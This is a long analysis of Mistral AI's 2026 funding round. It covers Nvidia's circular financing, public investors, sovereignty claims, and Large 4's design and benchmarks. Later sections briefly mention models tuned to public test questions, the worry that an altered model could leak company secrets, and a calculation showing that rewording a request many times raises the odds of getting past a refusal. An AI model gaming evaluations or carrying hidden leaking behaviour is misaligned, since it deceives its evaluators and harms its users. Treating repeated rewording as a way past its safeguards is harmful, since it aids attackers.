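Nvidia has the most direct interest of the three, because Mistral spends much of its money on Nvidia's products. Nvidia says Mistral's first site is running 18,000 of its GB200 systems. These probably overlap with the 13,800 GB300 chips that Mistral financed with a bank loan, because the site has only 44 megawatts of power. Two separate sets would need about 64 megawatts at the 2 kilowatts per chip that Mensch gave the French parliament.

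Mistral would have to spend almost €5 billion on chips, networking and storage to grow from 44 to 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, at the €31 million per megawatt estimated earlier. Most of that would presumably go to Nvidia. The amount is modest for Nvidia, which makes around $200 billion of cash a year, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* (2026). But Nvidia has another reason to help smaller customers, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips and could buy fewer of Nvidia's.

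Nvidia is also helping to develop the planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, and Mistral is a founding member of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that develop open models together. Free models that run well on Nvidia's hardware give more organisations a reason to buy it, so Nvidia can gain from Mistral's research even when Mistral earns nothing from that research.

### When the investor's money comes back

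When a supplier invests in its own customer, some of the money can come back as sales. Critics call this *circular financing* and say it makes demand look stronger than it is. This criticism spread in September 2025, when Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI to help pay for data centres. Fortune (2025) reported growing unease among investors that the sector's revenues didn't justify its valuations.

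If Nvidia pays €100 for new Mistral shares and Mistral spends all of it on a data centre, about €72 goes on chips, networking and storage, based on the cost breakdown used earlier. This example assumes that Nvidia supplies all of that equipment and that it costs €25 to make.

- Nvidia's reported sales = €72
- Nvidia's gross profit = €72 − €25 = €47
- net cash Nvidia has spent = €100 + €25 − €72 = €53

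Nvidia now owns shares priced at €100 that cost it €53 in cash, and it has reported €72 of sales funded by its own investment. Someone who looked only at the sales would think Mistral had got that money elsewhere. If Mistral fails, Nvidia loses both the investment and the customer, which the Financial Times calls a "double blow".

The usual cautionary example is Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that lent its customers money to buy its products. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz notes that Lucent's revenue fell by 69%, from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. The collapse in telecoms spending would have hurt Lucent anyway, but the loans had made its sales look healthier than they were and later added to its losses.

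Suppliers in many industries finance their customers' purchases. Carmakers lend people money to buy their cars, and these are regarded as real sales because most buyers repay the loan out of their wages. Mistral's equivalent of wages is income from its customers. At the rental prices Mensch gave, €100 spent on a data centre would bring in about €116 over five years if Mistral rented out the chips, or nearly €200 if it ran models on them. If outside customers pay that, Nvidia's €100 will only have brought forward a purchase that they eventually paid for, but if the machines stand idle, the only demand for them will have come from Nvidia itself.

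The test, according to Tom's Hardware, is whether customers buy the chips because they need them or because the seller is helping to pay. It contrasts Nvidia's investments with a deal in which its rival AMD lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips. OpenAI has to find the money for the chips first, so the shares work more like a discount than a loan. But a big enough discount can also persuade a customer to buy more than it needs.

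The size of the support matters as much as its form. In July 2026 Nvidia was considering a guarantee of $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), and its shares fell 4.5% that morning. A guarantee is riskier than a shareholding, because an investor can lose only what it paid for its shares, while a guarantor has to pay the customer's debts if the customer can't. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told DW that Nvidia and the other large technology companies were financially strong enough that these links didn't threaten the whole industry. His assessment is reassuring about Nvidia's survival but doesn't show how much of the demand is real.

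| Investor | What it sells to the AI company | What it buys from the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, in Mistral | No direct sales announced | Models for its chip operations |
| ASML, in Mistral | Nothing | Models and future computing capacity |
| Nvidia, in Mistral | Chips and networking | Possibly computing capacity |
| Micron, in Anthropic | Memory and storage | Claude models |

The circular part of the deal, in which Nvidia's investment returns to it as sales, looks small. If Mistral spends half of the €3 billion round on data centres, about €1.1 billion will go on chips, networking and storage. Mistral didn't publish how much Nvidia invested, but an equal share among the 23 named investors would be €130 million. Even if Mistral spent all of that on Nvidia's products, it would cover only 12% of the purchases. Banks rather than Nvidia lent the money for the existing chips, and rely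 on the site's income for repayment.

That income is harder to judge because Nvidia will use part of the site, and Gide doesn't say how much or whether Nvidia pays for it. If Nvidia rents a large part, the banks' willingness to lend is weaker evidence of outside demand. How much Nvidia rents matters more than its shareholding, and the rental contract would show the amount.

Micron's position as an investor in Anthropic is closer to Nvidia's than to Samsung's, because Micron has a signed agreement to supply Anthropic. Neither company published the size of the investment or the supply agreement. But Anthropic raised $65 billion in that round and had a run rate of $47 billion by August, so it could have bought memory without Micron's help. Reuters' *Micron, Anthropic sign AI infrastructure supply agreement* (2026) describes AI developers as racing to secure components, which also suggests that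 Anthropic needed the memory more than Micron needed the sale.

Very little of Samsung's money is likely to return as sales. If a tenth of what Mistral pays Nvidia covers memory, and Samsung makes a third of that memory, Samsung gets back €2.40 of every €100 that Mistral spends on data centres. Both fractions are invented. ASML's link to Mistral's spending is even less direct. Mistral doesn't make chips, so it has no use for ASML's machines, whose main buyers are TSMC, Intel and Samsung, according to trend. ASML also can't make enough machines for its existing customers, so it would gain nothing by paying for extra demand.

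The shortage weakens the objection for the other suppliers too, since somebody else would probably buy any chip that Mistral didn't. But this argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. If many of the other buyers also depend on suppliers' money, circular financing is partly causing the shortage, which could end quickly if the suppliers stopped investing.

ASML and Samsung also pay Mistral for models, and ASML has committed to buying computing capacity. These purchases make demand for Mistral's products look stronger. Investors in September paid roughly 34 times Mistral's estimated annualized revenue, so if they valued all revenue alike, €10 million a year from ASML would add €340 million to Mistral's valuation. ASML's stake would gain more than €30 million, over three times what it paid for the software that year.

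ASML's pilots suggest it uses what it buys from Mistral, and Samsung has a strong reason to want models that run inside its own factories. Their orders are probably real but, like ASML's order for computing capacity, they are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies that don't own shares in Mistral. BNP Paribas is also both a customer and a shareholder. Mistral hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from its investors. A buyer of its shares should ask for that figure and for the revenue growth rate excluding those investors.

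## Public money and the claim of European independence

Part of the €3 billion came from investors that governments own or support. These investors want their shares to gain value, but they also want Europe to have an AI supplier whose service no foreign government can cut off. Mistral appeals to much the same desire when it pitches to customers.

### The Scaleup Europe Fund

The Scaleup Europe Fund, one of the round's two co-leads, buys shares in fast-growing European technology companies. The European Commission set it up so that the largest of these companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad, according to TNW. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the fund in her 2025 State of the Union address. Its final legal steps were complete by 5 August 2026, according to Debevoise (2026), the law firm that advises the fund's manager.

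EQT's *Scaleup Europe Fund* lists eleven founding investors. Two are public bodies, the European Commission and Denmark's export and investment fund, EIFO. The others include the insurer Allianz, the Dutch pension manager APG, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Novo Holdings of Denmark and Sweden's Wallenberg Investments. None is French, according to ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund*. The fund's target is about €5 billion, but EQT doesn't say how much each investor has promised, so the taxpayers' share is unclear.

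After a competition, the European Innovation Council (the EU body that finances new technology) chose EQT, which manages €291 billion in all, to lead the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, according to 1848's *European Innovation Council selects EQT to lead €5 Billion Scaleup Europe Fund*. In May, EQT (2026) proposed two of its partners, Ted Persson and Victor Englesson, to head the advisory team and a third, Christian Sinding, to chair the investment committee.

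EQT says it decides "independently and on commercial grounds alone". Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU commissioner responsible for start-ups, says the purpose is to scale European innovation "in our own strategic sectors, with our own capital". Both statements can be true if the EU picks the sectors, which include AI, quantum computing and space, and EQT picks the companies. Vestbee advises founders that being European or strategically important won't be enough to win EQT over, and they will also need a large market, strong growth and technology that rivals can't easily copy.

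The fund invests from Series B onwards, usually €30 million to €300 million at a time, and can put €500 million or more into one company over several rounds. EQT plans to make more than half of the investments in early companies and the rest in established leaders that should produce returns sooner. The first was in an established company, ICEYE, which is Finnish and operates radar satellites. In August EQT (2026) announced that the fund had co-led a €1 billion financing for ICEYE, €450 million of which came from selling new shares at a valuation above €10 billion.

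Lepke, Braun and colleagues at EQT, who announced the investment, said it was the fund's third but gave neither the amount nor the terms. If the fund invested an amount in its usual range, it bought between 0.14% and 1.4% of Mistral. A co-lead's stake would probably be nearer the top of that range, and EQT allows for larger investments. Journal du Net reported that European investors supplied half of the round, about €1.5 billion, so even €300 million from the fund would be a fifth of the European money.

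Lepke and colleagues also promise Mistral access to "one of the world's largest data centre franchises" through EQT. If Mistral rents space there, some of the fund's money could go to other businesses that EQT manages. The access may well be useful to a company that needs data centres quickly, but the fund's investors have a reason to check how much rent Mistral pays.

### Governments as shareholders and customers

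Luxembourg was already a Mistral customer when it bought shares in the Series D, fifteen months after the two signed a partnership. The country's prime minister and four other ministers signed the agreement on 17 June 2025, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). It covers AI for government departments and public research, and Mistral promised to open offices in the country. Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) adds that the defence ministry has a separate contract to bring AI tools into the work of the armed forces.

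Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, invested in Mistral before the Series C and again in both the Series C and the Series D. Belfius, a bank that the Belgian state took over in 2011, took part in the September round. Fortune (2025) named Belfius among Mistral's best-known clients.

| Investor | Public link | Known to have invested by | Amount in the Series D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaleup Europe Fund | European Commission and EIFO among its investors | Series D | Not disclosed |
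| Luxembourg | National government | Series D | Not disclosed |
| Bpifrance | French public investment bank | Before the Series C | Not disclosed |
| Belfius | Bank taken over by the Belgian state | Before the Series D | Not disclosed |

The French military is also a customer. Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack* describes a framework agreement that the Ministry for the Armed Forces signed on 16 December 2025, under its defence AI agency, AMIAD. Such agreements normally set the terms on which a ministry can place orders, without committing it to a particular amount. Sacra regards such work as a way into budgets that governments reserve for suppliers under European control.

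*France's Mistral raises €3B for AI with an accent on sovereignty* (Lunden, 2026) also lists Germany, England, Singapore and the Netherlands among the governments that work with Mistral, but notes that they use other companies' tools too. None of these contracts has a published value. Mensch estimates that public bodies provide about 20% of software revenue. At the annual run rate of roughly $730 million estimated for August, that would be at most about $150 million a year.

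That makes governments important customers, but too small a group to justify a €21 billion valuation on their own. Orders from a government that owns shares in Mistral are also weaker evidence of demand, for the same reason as orders from ASML. The French state's position is the most awkward, since it buys from Mistral, owns part of it through Bpifrance, and promotes it through the president. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes earlier criticism of the gap between Macron's rhetoric and what such a young company had achieved.

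### The American export ban

On 12 June 2026, the day Bloomberg reported the funding talks, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the episode as part of a system in which American companies in practice need government approval, though no law requires a licence.

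A hypothetical insurer in Lyon that used one of those models to sort claims would have lost it for nineteen days, with no way to restore access even if it had paid all its bills on time. It could probably have switched to an older model, but its staff would have had to test that model first and explain the disruption to the regulator. If the insurer had instead run an open-weight model on its own servers, the order would not have affected it.

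The episode alarmed businesses and governments already worried about relying on American technology, according to Oman Observer's *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article. Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, told Landauro and Howcroft, without naming Anthropic, that there was "politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that customers had to protect their supply.

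It is less certain whether the ban increased Mistral's sales. Lepke and colleagues write that American restrictions are "further reinforcing demand" for sovereign AI, but they had just invested in Mistral, their article is labelled as marketing, and they give no figures. There is no good evidence that the ban raised the share price either. Bloomberg's sources were already discussing a valuation of roughly €20 billion on the day of the order, so the negotiators had almost certainly discussed that price beforehand.

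### Testing the claim of sovereignty

Mistral defines AI as sovereign when an organisation keeps its data within its own boundaries, can control and customise its models, has private and predictable computing, and can fully control and audit its systems in production.

This definition is not specific to Europe. A bank in Singapore could have all four kinds of control, even though Mistral is a foreign company there. The political claim that Mistral makes Europe independent of the United States comes more from politicians and Mistral's investors, and is much harder to defend.

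When a customer installs a model on its own servers, nobody else sees the data, as a speaker explained at a Paris city hearing (Ville de Paris, 2025). Running the model on Nvidia's American chips doesn't send Nvidia the data, and owning shares in Mistral gives American and Korean investors no right to read customers' files. The protection is weaker on machines that belong to someone else. American law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store in Europe, so a customer that reaches Mistral's French data centres through Microsoft's cloud may lose some of that protection.

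Mistral's claim of independence is strong for models whose weights it has published, because neither its shareholders nor the US government can take back a customer's copy. But those copies won't improve on their own, and Mistral could keep its future models closed, as it has with some earlier ones. Its shareholders might encourage this if closed models earned more.

Customers don't need Mistral for this kind of control either. FrenchWeb names the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai as leading developers of open-weight models, and argues that openness no longer sets Mistral apart. A European buyer may still prefer a French supplier for legal or political reasons, especially in defence.

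Customers also need powerful hardware to run large models. FrenchWeb reports that Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and that Mistral promised to release the weights on 27 October. Using only a fraction of the parameters for each token reduces the computation, but the machine must still hold the whole model in memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. One of Nvidia's GB300 processors has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a customer needs at least four of them to run the model.

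Computing is the weakest part of the claim. Techzine reports that Mistral's computing service runs on GB300 chips. An American company designs these chips, and the American government can block their export. A new ban wouldn't turn off the chips Mistral already has, but it could prevent Mistral from buying those it needs to reach its 2027 target, so its computing is only partly "predictable".

Nvidia's shareholding doesn't solve this problem. It gives Nvidia a small extra reason to supply Mistral, but Nvidia would still have to obey an export order. Samsung can't replace Nvidia, because it makes memory and Mistral would still need processors. Any European company building AI data centres has much the same problem, since no European chipmaker sells comparable processors in large numbers. Lepke and colleagues claim only that Mistral's European data centres let customers "further reduce dependency"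 on the large American cloud companies.

A customer that runs the whole system itself can record what the system does, test changes before they go live and shut it down. The customer needs nothing from Samsung or Mistral's American shareholders to do this, though the system usually runs on American chips. It may rely heavily on the engineers Mistral sends to its offices. If those engineers are the only people who understand how the parts fit together, the customer depends on a few people from Paris instead of a foreign supplier.

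There is also little public evidence of how many such systems exist. Lunden finds much of Mistral's announcement "notional" and notes that supporting a company's "transformation" is different from running its important services. Lunden also doubts that sovereignty was the original aim. When Mistral raised its seed round in 2023, Mensch said the founders' motivation was "To make AI useful."

### Who can control Mistral

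There are different kinds of power over Mistral, including owning its shares, controlling its decisions, making the laws it must obey and being able to cut off its supplies. A company can be mostly European by one of these measures and heavily dependent on the United States by another.

| Kind of power | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Europeans about two thirds, others about one third | Receiving part of the profits and of any sale price |
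| Votes | Not public | Choosing directors, approving a sale |
| Law | France and the EU over Mistral, the United States over exports of American chips | Blocking takeovers, restricting exports, demanding data |
| Supply | Nvidia for new chips, Mistral for updates and hosted services | Delaying growth or ending a service |

The two-thirds figure comes from Journal du Net and is consistent with the stakes already estimated for the founders, ASML and Samsung. Some reports get the shareholdings wrong. Techzine, for example, called ASML the "majority shareholder" after the Series C, when it owned about 11%.

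Much less is public about voting rights. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French type of company whose founders and investors can largely decide how to distribute voting power. A share may carry several votes or none, and a small investor may have the right to veto a sale. ASML's committee seat is only advisory, and Luxembourg, Bpifrance and the Scaleup Europe Fund have announced no special rights.

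The founders still hold the three top jobs, but little else is known about their control, and any figure for their personal stakes is a guess. digidai's blog post *The April 2023 Founding That Shook European Tech* (2025) put each founder's wealth above $1.1 billion when Mistral was worth $14 billion, but gave no basis for the figure. If nearly all of that wealth was Mistral shares, each founder owned about 8%, and the Series D would have reduced this to just under 7%, or about 20% for the three together. They would need allies to win a contested decision if every share carried one vote, but would have a narrow majority if their own shares carried four votes each and all others carried one.

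People without a top job or a large known stake can also have influence. A Bloomberg profile that Fortune republished in January 2025 describes Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a board member who runs the health insurer Alan, as instrumental in setting up Mistral. He took credit for bringing in a "large majority" of its backers and shaped its commercial strategy.

When Mistral was worth €5.8 billion, Apple was reportedly considering seriously whether to buy it. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, an MP asked what the government would do to protect French and European digital sovereignty from such a takeover. France can block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, which is probably a better defence than a public fund's 1% stake, but this power does not reduce dependence on foreign chips.

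For the hypothetical insurer in Lyon, shareholder votes matter mostly over the long term. A new owner could close the research laboratory or stop publishing weights, but couldn't delete the model already on the insurer's servers. An American ban on chip exports could be a more immediate problem, even if Europeans owned every share in Mistral.

### Whether governments should invest

Supporters of public investment point to a shortage of European money for large, late rounds. Lepke and colleagues cite the European Investment Bank's finding that 82% of EU scale-up deals from 2013 to 2023 had a foreign lead investor. They argue that when companies seek capital abroad, ownership leaves Europe too. European Business Magazine's *EQT’s New Mission* cites Skype, which Microsoft bought, and Spotify, which listed its shares in the United States. Each decision made sense for the founders, but much of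 the later gain went to American investors.

Zaharieva and von der Leyen make the political version of this argument, that Europe should finance its own strategic industries. After the Series C, Clara Chappaz, then France's outgoing digital minister, told AFP that ASML's investment showed Europe could "build strong digital sovereignty". Mistral, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, called for public and private investment in AI infrastructure built in Europe in a white paper on the continent's AI policy.

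The usual objection to public investment is that governments are bad at choosing companies. European Business Magazine agrees when a state runs the fund directly, and expects such funds to move slowly, put politics first and earn poor returns. It sees the choice of EQT as the answer, because a commercial manager has a reputation and future fees to protect. That helps, but EQT also knows what the Commission hopes to see, so refusing to back Europe's best-known AI company in the fund's first months would have been uncomfortable, even for purely commercial reasons.

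Mistral is also a poor example of a company short of capital. American funds have competed to invest in it since it was a month old, and 23 investors joined the September round. If others would have bought the shares the fund bought at the same price, public money changed who owns a small part of Mistral but not how much it could spend. A shortage of capital is easier to see among the younger companies that EQT says will make up more than half of the fund's investments.

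The fund also did not change who led the round. Samsung is Korean and PSG Equity is American, so the bank's statistics would count the Series D as another deal with a foreign lead investor, like the seed round, the Series A and the Series B. Only the Series C, which ASML led, would not be counted that way. A supporter could fairly reply that two European-backed leads in two years is an improvement, and that the fund has only just started.

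The price is a more serious worry. Lunden finds it unclear how the round relates to Mistral's current business, and notes that many people fear the whole AI industry is a bubble. Public investors paid the same price as everyone else in the round, around 34 times Mistral's estimated run rate. If the fund invested €300 million, and Mistral reaches its $1 billion run rate but is then valued at only ten times that, the fund's shares would be worth about €120 million, unless it has a right to be repaid first. The loss of €180 million would be 3.6% of a €5 billion fund. The fund could bear that on one investment, but less easily if its other AI companies lost value at the same time, as they probably would if the boom ended.

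## Whether the money can close the gap with richer rivals

Mistral's €3 billion was worth about $3.5 billion. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion, nearly 19 times as much, and OpenAI raised $122 billion, nearly 35 times as much.

| Company | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $3.5bn | $24.8bn | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% |
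| OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn | 14.3% |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that all the money bought new shares. On that basis, Anthropic sold less than half as large a share of the company as Mistral did. If Mistral had tried to raise $65 billion at its own pre-money valuation, the new investors would have owned three quarters of the company.

Anthropic also earns far more. At its August run rate, customers were paying it about $3.9 billion a month, more than Mistral's whole round, though it has to cover its costs out of that. Both American companies were heading for stock market listings in June, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, and a listing would let them raise more.

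These totals somewhat exaggerate the difference in research budgets, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend part of their money on running models for many more users than Mistral does. But the gap is still very large. At Mensch's figure of €43 million per megawatt, Anthropic's round would pay for about 1,300 megawatts, while Mistral's would pay for about 70.

### What Mistral has released since the round

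Mistral's main release since September is Mistral Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October, two days after the planned date reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026).

Engineers call Large 4's design, which uses only 49 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters for each token, a *mixture of experts*. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter helps to process every token. Large 4 instead keeps most of its parameters in groups called experts. A small routing network sends each token to 4 of 128 experts, plus a shared one that processes every token, according to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token:

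- Large 4: 2 × 49 billion = 98 billion operations per token
- a dense model of the same size: 2 × 1.05 trillion = 2.1 trillion operations per token

The same chips can therefore, in principle, process about 21 times as many tokens, but the saving depends on the number of users because the whole model still takes up memory. A hosting service with thousands of users can keep most of the experts in use. A bank that runs the model for a few hundred employees has to buy the same minimum hardware and will leave much of it idle. Mistral's cloud business therefore probably gains more from this design than customers who host the model themselves.

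Running costs were still the preview's biggest weakness, according to LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026). *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral says the final version produces 30% fewer output tokens on one coding test. If that held for every task and the price per token stayed the same, a fourfold cost difference would shrink to about 2.8 times.

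Large 4's price is also a problem for Mistral's margins. Maier gives it as $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, about 40% below the prices Mensch used when he told the French inquiry how profitable hosted models could be. If Large 4 produced tokens at the same speed as the model in his example, a megawatt would bring in about €10 million a year, down from €17 million and no more than Mistral could get by renting out the chips. Large 4 may well run faster, and it would have to for hosting it to bring in more than renting out the chips.

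### What the new money could change

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own data centres. Franzen rounds the number to 4,000 and says the training took roughly two months. Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, describes each of the 3,800 as a unit with two graphics processors, which would bring the total to 7,600. The lower count is more likely, because 7,600 processors would need about 15 megawatts at the 2 kilowatts each that Mensch gave, and Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that the cluster was 10 megawatts.

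Mensch told the inquiry that renting a GPU costs €20,000 a year. At that price, 3,800 GPUs for two months would cost about €13 million, less than half a percent of the September round. That figure leaves out failed experiments, data, salaries and the training that came after the preview, so developing the model certainly cost much more.

Renting the chips for a training run ten times as large would cost about €130 million, which Mistral could now easily afford. But the run would need 76 megawatts for two months, and Mistral has 44 running, some of which it needs for customers. It can use the money to add capacity only as fast as new sites open or other companies have chips to rent out.

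Large 4 is evidence of what Mistral could do with its earlier money, but it shows little about what this round bought. Mistral released the preview four weeks after announcing the deal, so a two-month training run must have started before Samsung signed. Models trained on new capacity in 2027 will be better evidence of the investment's effect.

Extra computing power could show results sooner through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked. Deutscher reports that Mistral ran tens of thousands of attempts at once, producing 33 billion tokens a day, and used just under half of those tokens to refine the model. Stock attributed the improvements between the preview and the final version to three more weeks of this training. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%.

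### How Large 4 compares

Artificial Analysis scored the preview of Mistral's Large 4 at 38 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. That put it behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

Three weeks later the preview's score fell to 25, although the model hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis had published a new version of the index, in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

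Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. Opus 5.5 didn't lose points on the new tests, so they weren't simply harder for every model. The old index therefore probably overstated the performance of open models, including Mistral's. The gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights grew from 12 points to 26. Artificial Analysis emphasises a gap of 3 to 12 points, but Le Fil IA notes that this range includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Moonshot model that nobody can download.

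The final version of Large 4 scores 26, ranking tenth of the 23 models in the comparison Maier cites. The table shows this score alongside the results of other tests from outside Mistral.

| Test | Who runs it | Mistral Large 4 | A leading Chinese open model | A leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Artificial Analysis | 26 | Several score higher | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
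| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | 48% | GLM-5.3, about 48% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 60.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | – |
| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% | – |

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its leads in the table are a point or less, too small to mean much. Mistral told Nolan that the model narrowly led the Coding Agent Index, while its own announcement calls the result "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, from Z.ai. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) finds that the revised Artificial Analysis tests show gaps in the model's programming ability. Mistral's case is stronger on efficiency, since Large 4 reached its tie with GLM-5.3 using 47% fewer tokens per task.

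Some of Mistral's other evidence comes from tests it ran or commissioned. In a blind comparison by the data company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of cases and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's in 56%. They preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5's in only 22%, a result that is more believable than the other two because it is unfavorable to Mistral.

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but in Mistral's own chart DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores six points higher on the Cyber Index. Large 4 does have the highest score of any model, 82%, on one part of that index, in which models must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero on this part because they refuse the task. Large 4 is therefore useful to a security team that needs this work done, but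 its score doesn't show that it is more skilled than the models that refused.

Mistral is therefore about level with the best Chinese open models at coding, behind them in general ability, and far behind the best closed models. The new money is more likely to close the gap with the Chinese developers than the gap with the closed models. That might be enough for many of Mistral's customers, since a European defence ministry that has ruled out Chinese models and American suppliers only needs the best remaining model.

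Stock encourages customers to rule out the Chinese models. He told Nolan that China might put export controls on them, and that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. The export argument is weak for models already published, because Stock also says nobody can cut off access once the weights are public. Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry, since inspecting a trillion parameters won't reliably reveal it. But Mistral hosts GLM for its customers, so it evidently considers at least one Chinese model safe enough to sell.

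The licence for Large 4 may do more to protect Mistral's income. Maier explains that businesses can use and modify the model for free, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. Rival hosting companies therefore can't undercut Mistral just by downloading Large 4, as they can with a model under a standard open-source licence.

### Catching up or selling something else

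Mensch said on France Inter on 8 October that Mistral was "a few months" from catching up with the American companies. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) quotes him calling Large 4 a technological leap that came from training with much more computing power. He also predicted that Mistral's models would become much better at mathematics in the coming months.

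Stock's best evidence is that Mistral matched GLM-5.3 at coding with a 10-megawatt cluster, which he called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". A company that is behind can also copy methods that others spent years finding, so catching up should cost less than leading.

The three weeks of training that added 13 points on Terminal-Bench raised Large 4 only from 25 to 26 on the more general Intelligence Index, which also had a minor update in between. The training seems to have improved mainly the skills it targeted. At one point every three weeks, Mistral would need nearly two years to reach Opus 5.5's 58, even if Anthropic released nothing better in the meantime. Progress won't be that regular, and a larger training run could produce a jump, but nothing published so far makes "a few months" likely.

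Mensch didn't say whether he meant matching the American models of October 2026 or the ones available when Mistral catches up. A fair test would use the newer models. He was right if, by the summer of 2027, Mistral has a model within a few points of the best American one on tests with unpublished answers, and wrong if the gap is still 20 points or more, however well Mistral does on tests it picks itself.

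Other observers think Mistral should compete on something else. The column in Le Monde Informatique argued in June that Mistral would be the wrong company to bet on if the market were only a race to build the biggest model. In the columnist's view, companies will eventually demand the same security, predictability and control from AI as from their other software, and Mistral can sell them that. The columnist once worked for Brian Hall, whose appointment as Mistral's marketing chief prompted the article, so the opinion isn't wholly detached, although it is unflattering about Mistral's models.

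The August criticism that Mistral had given up on leading models looks weaker since the release of Large 4, the company's largest model so far. The criticism would become more plausible if the next flagship used no more computing power than Large 4, or if Mistral built it on another developer's weights.

On the column's view, Mistral's sales will keep growing even if its models stay behind. That view would be wrong if large customers left for better closed models when their contracts ended, or kept control of their data by running Chinese models without Mistral's help. Contract renewals will be the best evidence, but many of Mistral's contracts last several years, so most renewals won't come for a while.

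Both views could be right. A customer that values control still wants a good model, and if Large 4's successors fall too far behind, it would have to give up a lot of performance to keep that control. Suppose a bank's engineers finish 60 of 100 routine coding tasks with a closed model and 40 with Mistral's. To choose Mistral, the bank must value keeping its data at home more than the work on the other 20 tasks. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from regulated industries, so some customers evidently do. Even if Mistral never catches up, it can narrow the gap, which would make its product easier to sell.

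### Mistral's safety testing

Mistral can't recall model weights once it has published them, which protects its customers but is also a safety problem. If OpenAI finds criminals misusing a closed model, it can block their accounts or withdraw the model. Mistral can do this only on its own service, so its investors are helping to pay for releases that can't be reversed if they are misused elsewhere.

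This matters more for Large 4 because Mistral promotes the model for cyber defence. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and attackers use many of the same steps. Mistral said in its October announcement that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with reduced moderation and stronger cyber capabilities before it released the weights. That version is not part of the public release, according to Maier.

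In Mistral's main published safety result, the final model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over the relevant prompts in three public test sets. Mistral measured 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are Mistral's own measurements, but they are specific enough for others to repeat.

A refusal rate of 96.6% sounds safer than it is. If a model fails to refuse 3.4% of attempts, and a user can keep rewording the same request, the chance of success after 20 attempts is:

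- 1 − 0.966²⁰ = 50%

This calculation is too simple because it treats each attempt as independent, while a model may refuse some requests every time and accept others every time. But a patient attacker clearly has better odds than the average suggests.

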